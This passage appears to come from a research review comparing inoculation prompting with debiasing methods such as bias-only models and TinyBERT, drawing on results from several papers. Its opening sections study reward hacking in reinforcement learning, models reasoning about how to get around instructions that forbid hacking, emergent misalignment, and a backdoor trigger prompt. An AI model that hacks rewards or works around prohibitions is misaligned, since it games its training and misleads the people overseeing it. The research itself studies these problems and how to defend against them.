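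The earlier calculation also shows a drawback of generating responses with a discouraging prompt. Let p_g be the share of responses that are hacks under the prompt used for generation. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the push towards hacking under the permissive prompt is p_g(1 − p_g). If the discouraging prompt keeps hacks to 0.1% of responses, the push is only about 0.001, compared with 0.25 if the permissive prompt were used for generation and raised hacks to 50%.

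But the push toward hacking does not depend on how often the model would hack under the permissive prompt. In supervised inoculation, a prompt that already elicits the trait leaves less to learn. Here it doesn't, because any honest answers in the batch are unlikely under the permissive prompt, and training pushes their probability down harder. So in this simplified case, recontextualization helps by making hacks rarer and tying the remaining ones to a context that permits them, not by explaining them away. Algorithms that correct for the change of prompt could behave differently.

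Another possible drawback is that when a model hacks despite a discouraging prompt, its answer may contain reasoning about how to get around the instruction, and changing the prompt afterwards does not remove that reasoning. If such reasoning is why prohibition made Anthropic's models worse, recontextualization could reinforce it under a more permissive prompt.

Vili Kohonen, a co-author of *Inoculation Adapters*, still prefers inoculation adapters to inoculation prompting for the most capable models, combined with other ways of steering exploration. Kohonen argues that inoculation is suited to preventing bad generalization from mixed data, and that developers should not use it to reduce reward hacking itself. The results above mostly fit this view. Inoculation greatly reduced the side effects of hacking at Anthropic, but it protected Qwen3-4B only weakly against the hack itself. *Countdown-Code*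 is an exception.

### Does it matter what the prompt means?

A bias-only model only adds its log-probabilities to the main model's, with no reason for the shortcut. An inoculation prompt can also include an explanation of why the unwanted behavior is appropriate, and researchers disagree about whether that explanation affects the result.

On one view, an inoculation prompt works by changing what the model concludes about itself from its own hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend giving models an accurate understanding of their situation in training, including that exploiting a flawed test is expected and compatible with being broadly aligned. The model then has no reason to conclude that it is a bad sort of model because it hacks. On the other view, the prompt only elicits the behavior, so there is less pressure in training to change the model's general tendencies.

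A calculation with invented numbers shows why the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose training uses each answer as evidence about whether the model has a good or bad character, starting from a 1% probability that it is bad.

| Training prompt | Hacking rate, good character | Hacking rate, bad character | Chance of bad character after one hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not mention hacking | 0.1% | 90% | 90% |
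| Permits hacking | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| Forbids hacking | 0.01% | 50% | 98% |

When the prompt permits a hack, hacking is no longer evidence about whether the model is good, because a good model would hack too. This is equivalent to saying that the prompt elicits hacking from a good model. Any prompt to hack that a good model obeys would have this effect, whatever reason it includes.

The five-prompt comparison fits the first view well, since permission helped and prohibition hurt. But the prompts also differed in how much hacking they encouraged, as the different learning speeds in Golechha and colleagues' runs show. The educational version of the insecure-code data is better evidence because it changes only the reason for requesting the code.

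Several supervised experiments favor the second view. Inoculation adapters contain no words and describe no situation, yet they suppress unwanted traits at least as well as prompts do. The invented token in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* names a kind of behavior without justifying it. With the help of clean examples, it worked against misalignment from harmful advice in three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" calls the model evil instead of excusing its behavior, yet it prevented emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1. Inoculation in supervised training therefore does not require an accurate or innocent explanation.

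Reinforcement learning could still be different, because the model reasons about its situation while it writes the answers that it learns from. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* provides some evidence for this. It included control documents in which the quarantine token had a harmless meaning, such as a mode where the model relates everything to baking. These documents still reduced misalignment in supervised training, by an average of 9 points on risky-advice questions and 13 on others, but they failed in reinforcement learning. So meaning mattered more in reinforcement learning, but the documents about unsafe behavior both described and excused it, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the description from that of the excuse.

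Jose and Stastny tested whether believing the explanation is enough. Before reinforcement learning, they trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model then praised reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own hacks. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents. Misalignment scores for individual runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them.

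This counts against the idea that a model only needs to accept that hacking is harmless. But the belief may have been shallow, because 200 million tokens of documents is little compared with the text that first linked hacking to misalignment. The researchers found that documents could create a new link. A model that had read that reward hackers favor consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results, reasoned more in that way after it learned to hack. They conclude that such documents can add an association more easily than override one.

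The experiment provides less evidence about the second view, because it had no absorber to remove. The documents made the model quicker to hack, so they supplied some of the behavior, but their effect stayed in the weights after training. A prompt with the same message worked in the same environment, and developers can remove it after training.

Using inoculation adapters in reinforcement learning would be a more direct test. An adapter could make the model hack from the first step without giving it a reason to. If the adapter prevented broader misalignment as effectively as a permissive prompt, the prompt's explanation would be unnecessary in reinforcement learning too. A simpler test would compare two prompts that elicit equal amounts of hacking before training, one that calls hacking acceptable and one that calls the model evil.

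## Debiasing's findings on unknown biases, weak experts and evaluation

The writer of an inoculation prompt has to know which behavior to excuse or request. The first debiasing methods had the same limitation, because someone had to discover a shortcut such as word overlap before anyone could build a bias-only model for it. Later debiasing work partly removed this limitation and also found failures that could affect inoculation.

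### Catching a shortcut that nobody has named

A small model tends to learn the easiest patterns in its training data and lacks the capacity for much else. Sanh and colleagues used this to build a bias-only model without specifying which shortcut it should learn. They fine-tuned TinyBERT, which has about 4 million parameters, on the same complete MNLI sentence pairs as the main model, a BERT with 110 million parameters.

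They then sorted by hand 1,000 training pairs that TinyBERT had confidently misclassified. It had predicted contradiction for 46% of them, and nearly all of those had a negation word in the hypothesis. It had predicted entailment for another 51%, mostly pairs whose premise and hypothesis shared at least five words. TinyBERT had therefore found both shortcuts that earlier researchers had identified by hand. It also seemed to link words like "dull" and "boring" with contradiction, which the researchers had not been looking for.

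The rest of the method is ordinary product-of-experts training with TinyBERT frozen. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over six runs. In the last row, the researchers added some of the ordinary training loss back in.

| Model | Ordinary MNLI items | HANS, overlap is right | HANS, overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT alone | 66.9 | 99.8 | 0.4 |
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 |
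| BERT, product with TinyBERT | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 |
| BERT, product plus ordinary loss | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 |

On HANS as a whole, the product with TinyBERT raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.8%, about what the 2019 product of experts achieved with hand-built overlap features. But TinyBERT, like other bias-only models, helps only if the data contain counterexamples to the bias. When Sanh and colleagues planted a token that matched the right label in nearly every training example, the debiased model's accuracy fell too.

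Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, trained the small and large models together. They also gave the small model its own loss, weighted at 0.2, to encourage it to learn any pattern simple enough for it to use. To stop both models from learning the same clue, they fit each model's final layer separately to predict the label. If both models then use "not" as evidence for contradiction, their product counts the word twice and becomes overconfident. Training can correct this by removing the clue from one model.

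On VQA-CP, a test with questions about pictures, accuracy rose from 57.65% to 68.44%, close to the 70.32% reached with a bias-only model built for the known shortcut. Part of the gain came from using the small model at test time to rule out very unlikely answers, and accuracy was 66.10% without this step. The gain on HANS was smaller, from 61.04% to 64.43%.

Two failed variants are more relevant to inoculation. When both models had the same capacity, the results were often worse than with no debiasing. Training the small model first and then freezing it also failed, sometimes leaving the main model close to chance. Clark and colleagues had chosen small models that do well when trained alone, and they think these models had learned far more than the bias.

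A prompted language model is the learner itself and has the same capacity, so its selectivity has to come from the wording of the prompt. Someone must therefore name the trait. Tan and colleagues relaxed this requirement a little with a backdoor prompt that mentioned only an "unusual behaviour" after an unusual token, but they still had to suspect that a trigger existed.

### Could a weak model supply an unwanted trait?

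The closest existing method is the inoculation adapter, but Riché and colleagues trained their adapters on examples chosen to show the unwanted trait. A true counterpart to TinyBERT would be trained on the mixed training data, and only its weakness would determine what it learned. None of the inoculation experiments described so far tested this.

The absorber might not need to be small. Sanh and colleagues describe parallel work by Utama and colleagues, who used a full-sized BERT trained on only 2,000 examples as the weak model. The main model then scored 55.2% on the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading, about the same as when TinyBERT was the weak model. A developer could similarly train an adapter on the mixed data for a few steps, freeze it and then start the main training.

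With a separate small language model, the developer would also have to avoid absorbing ordinary grammar. One option is to use only what brief fine-tuning changed:

softmax(log p_m + log p_after − log p_before)

Here p_m is the main model's probability for each possible next token, and the other two terms are the small model's probabilities after and before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning raised the small model's probability of a Spanish first word from 0.1% to 50%, the difference would add log 500, or about 6.2, to that word's score. It would add almost nothing to the scores of common English words whose probability barely changed.

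The larger obstacle is that a weak model learns the easy patterns, whether or not developers want them. Every answer in the Spanish and capitals data has both traits, so a weak model would probably learn both, and the main model would learn neither. In Riché and colleagues' cipher data, the unwanted trait was the harder one to learn. Llama could barely write the cipher after 5,000 examples, so a briefly trained absorber could not have produced it.

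A weak model may be more useful for finding traits than for absorbing them. Developers could fine-tune a small model on their data, look at how its answers to ordinary questions change, and then write an inoculation prompt for any new trait they dislike. This would be like reading TinyBERT's 1,000 mistakes, and a person would still decide which traits to suppress.

### Experts that capture more than the bias

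Sanh and colleagues also tried larger weak models. With a weak model of 41 million parameters, the main model correctly classified 97% of the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads, but only 3% of those where overlap correctly indicates entailment, and 28% of ordinary MNLI items, which is below chance. It had learned to reject entailment almost every time words overlapped. The larger weak model had solved too many of the training pairs, so the main model learned mostly from the unusual pairs that were left.

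Even a suitably weak expert may take useful examples away from the main model. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, examined pairs that both a bias-only model and an ordinary BERT classified correctly. They measured how much each model relied on each token by deleting one token at a time and recording how far the correct label's score fell, then compared the two models' patterns of reliance. Two people judged 1,000 pairs by eye, and their judgments closely matched the automatic comparison.

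On MNLI, the two models relied on different words in about 32% of these pairs, which make up nearly a fifth of the whole validation set. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the share was about a third with one bias-only model and close to half with TinyBERT. In one MNLI pair, the bias-only model predicted contradiction mainly from the word "never", while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis. Debiasing would give this pair little weight, even though BERT was already relying on sensible words.

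Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that reducing the weight of such pairs wastes training data. They did not train a model that kept the pairs at full weight, so the loss in accuracy is unknown. They also point out that a model relying on different words may be using a different shortcut.

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, tried to make the bias-only expert rely more purely on shortcuts. An ordinary bias-only model divides its probability among all the labels, so lowering one label's probability raises the others, and the model may become confident about a sentence pair that contains no shortcut. The researchers trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label, such as "contradiction" or "not contradiction", and weighted the training examples so that each classifier concentrated on shortcuts for its own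 label. They then trained the main model in a product of experts as usual.

| Bias-only model | Ordinary MNLI items | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary TinyBERT | 83.3 | 67.9 |
| One classifier per label, stopped early | 83.3 | 71.0 |
| One classifier per label, full training | 82.7 | 72.6 |

Stopping early raised accuracy on HANS by three points without lowering it on ordinary items. Having three classifiers does not by itself explain the gain, because three ordinary small models together reached only 68.5% on HANS. A purer expert therefore seems to improve the trade-off, although Jeon and colleagues measured accuracy rather than how many useful examples they had saved.

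### Over-broad prompts and lost desired traits

An inoculation prompt is too broad in the same sense if it also makes the desired trait more likely, as when the request for playfulness also made empathy more likely. But even a strong prompt leaves much of an answer undecided, so training on that answer can still teach the desired trait, whereas a classified pair provides only one label to learn from.

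This does not mean inoculation has fewer drawbacks overall, because fixed prompts can also suppress desired traits through conditionalization, which a bias-only model does not cause. A weakened desired trait alone therefore does not show that the prompt was too broad. A more direct check is to measure how each prompt affects the desired trait before any training, as Riché and colleagues did.

A finer check would compare four versions of each answer, in Spanish and English, with and without capitals. A well-targeted Spanish prompt should make both Spanish versions more likely by about the same factor. If it favored the capitalized versions, it would also be absorbing part of the desired trait. Unlike counting traits in sampled answers, this check works even when the prompt elicits a trait too rarely to appear in a sample.

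Wasted learning could also appear outside the two traits. *Don't Inoculate Everything* compared stratified inoculation with ordinary fine-tuning on tests of general ability. The inoculated models did better on average on MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, which test mathematics and broad academic knowledge, and about equally well on following precise instructions. This is reassuring, but because the training data were not meant to teach those skills, the result doesn't show how much of the data's useful content the prompts blocked.

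### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built six datasets with controlled shortcuts. Three use pairs of number lists, with questions such as which list starts with the larger number. The other three use sentence pairs that test synonyms, logic or common sense. In each dataset, a token reveals the label in some examples, and a match between the two inputs reveals it in others. The researchers debiased BERT against the token only and treated the match as an unnoticed shortcut.

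The table shows how strongly predictions followed each shortcut before and after product-of-experts debiasing. A value of 0.5 means the shortcut had no influence. The last column gives accuracy on items with neither shortcut, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Task | Token (targeted) | Match (hidden) | Accuracy without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger first number | 0.986 → 0.502 | 0.534 → 0.603 | 94.5% → 94.0% |
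| Larger sum | 0.978 → 0.499 | 0.606 → 0.627 | 83.0% → 80.8% |
| Divisibility of sums | 0.979 → 0.502 | 0.687 → 0.992 | 49.9% → 50.0% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.902 → 0.495 | 0.750 → 1.000 | 67.6% → 70.1% |
| Logic | 0.847 → 0.495 | 0.637 → 0.746 | 100% → 93.8% |
| Common sense | 0.924 → 0.477 | 0.727 → 1.000 | 50.2% → 50.6% |

In all six tasks, debiasing removed the token's influence but increased the match's influence. A researcher who tested only for the token would report six successes, even though accuracy without shortcuts clearly improved in only one task.

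This is probably because the bias-only model accounts for the examples with the token, so the main model learns mostly from the others. In those examples, the match is the easiest remaining way to predict the label. The shift was extreme for divisibility and common sense, two tasks that BERT failed to learn even when Ravichander and colleagues removed the match from the data.

Targeting several known shortcuts together is also difficult. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) built three bias-only models, which used word overlap, the hypothesis alone and sentence length. With the overlap model, BERT's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 71.0% on HANS but fell from 73.9% to 70.1% on pairs chosen to contradict word patterns in the hypothesis. With all three bias-only models in one product, accuracy on HANS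 was 61.5%, lower than without debiasing.

Double counting may explain part of this. Suppose all three models pick up the same pattern, and each gives entailment 60% and the other labels 20% each. Their product gives entailment 93%. If the true rate is still 60%, the main model has to put only about 5% on entailment to compensate, and it keeps that distortion after the three are removed. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation. They got a better result, 72.5% on HANS, by training three separate models, each debiased against one shortcut, and combining their predictions, but this method requires developers to run all three models in use.

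### What a hidden trait would look like under inoculation

A trait that the prompt does not mention often survives inoculation. For example, models still learned to write insecure code when the training prompt described only malice. To count as a shift like the one toward a hidden shortcut in debiasing, the trait would have to become stronger than it would have been after ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers.

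Such shifts should be rarer than in classification. Two shortcuts for the same label compete because either one can reduce the loss, whereas an answer needs both Spanish and capitals to match the data. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress individual formatting habits, the other habits weakened too, which is the opposite of a shift.

A shift is more likely when two traits can explain the same words. For example, both praise and agreement can explain an answer that tells the user they are right. Such a shift may have occurred when Wichers and colleagues used prompts that asked for praise, because some of those prompts increased agreement with wrong answers while reducing praise. This resembles the pattern in the six datasets, but the researchers were not testing for it and did not establish the cause.

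Inoculation may have an advantage when there are several unwanted traits. A single instruction can request all of them, and the model's response reflects how they overlap, whereas a product of three bias-only models treats them as independent. But an instruction that requests more traits may also absorb the desired one. *Don't Inoculate Everything* names this as an open problem, since each of its six setups has one desired and one unwanted trait, while real answers can have several unwanted traits to different degrees.

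A simple experiment would fine-tune a model on answers with three traits, such as French, capital letters and flattery, and inoculate against only one. If either of the other two became stronger than it does after ordinary fine-tuning, inoculation would have the same problem as debiasing.

### Tuning on the test distribution

Debiasing results can look better than they are if researchers choose settings by their performance on examples where the shortcut fails. Developers who don't know the shortcut can't choose settings this way. In *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) compared seven methods using the same network and tuning procedure for each dataset. They did not test the plain product of experts, but they did test RUBi, a related method that combines the outputs of the main model and a bias-only model differently.

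The researchers used three datasets, and no method did best on all of them: celebrity photos in which gender predicts hair color, questions about pictures, and a new set of handwritten digits with seven shortcuts, including background color and texture. RUBi raised accuracy on the photos, averaged equally across groups, from 80.3% to 87.2%. On the digits, where the researchers specified one shortcut at a time, its accuracy was 38.9%, against 42.0% for ordinary training. On the picture questions, accuracy fell from 44.8% to 24.1%. A method that amplifies whatever bias a second model finds, without any labels for it, had the highest accuracy on the digits, 56.6%, but did worse than ordinary training on the photos.

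To study tuning, Shrestha and colleagues trained models with nine combinations of settings and chose among them using the score

Acc(α) = Σ p_g^α · Acc_g / Σ p_g^α

where p_g is the share of examples in group g and Acc_g is the accuracy on that group. With α = 1, groups count in proportion to their size, as in ordinary validation data. With α = 0 they count equally, and with a negative α the rare groups count most.

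Suppose one group makes up 99% of the data. Model A scores 95% on that group and 50% on the rare group, while model B scores 90% and 80%. At α = 1, model A scores higher overall, with 94.6% against 89.9%. At α = 0, model B scores higher, with 85% against 72.5%. A researcher who tunes on balanced data would therefore report a debiased model that a developer with ordinary data would not have selected.

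RUBi's accuracy on blond men, who made up only 0.86% of the training photos, also varied widely with α, as did that of two other methods. The two methods that varied least did no better than ordinary training. The mixed-capacity ensembles had this problem too. Clark and colleagues tuned them on data where the shortcut fails, but limited the advantage this gave by using one setting for every task.

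### Checks for an inoculation study

Researchers can tune the wording of an inoculation prompt, and changing a single word can ruin its effect. If they pick the best prompt after training, its score will also partly reflect luck. If six prompts were equally good but their scores varied by 5 points from run to run, the best score from one run of each would be about 6 points too high on average. Averaging ten runs per prompt would reduce this error to about 2 points.

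Elicitation strength offers a partial solution that debiasing lacks, because researchers can measure it before training and without seeing the final test. It ranks good prompts only roughly, however, so studies still need other checks:

- Report every inoculation prompt tried, or fix the choice before the final test. Wichers and colleagues show both their best and worst prompts, and gave one competing method the best of seven test instructions. They also kept a test instruction for the restaurant reviews because it scored best, though it helped only slightly.
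- Test on held-out prompts, including kinds of prompt that played no part in training or selection. *Don't Inoculate Everything* did this and found that stratified inoculation still reduced the unwanted trait. It did not run an automated search for prompts that bring the trait back.
- Train a control model under an irrelevant prompt, with the same data and number of steps. This estimates how much of the effect comes from changing the context.
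- Train with several random seeds and show the individual runs. Wichers and colleagues used at least five for most results. An average can hide a trigger that works in only some runs, as the request for funny roleplay did in the Hitler experiments.
- Measure the desired trait under the same prompts as the unwanted one. A model that has learned neither trait would otherwise look like a success.
- Measure a few traits that the prompt does not name, and compare them with ordinary fine-tuning. Without this comparison, a shift like the one in the six datasets would go unnoticed.
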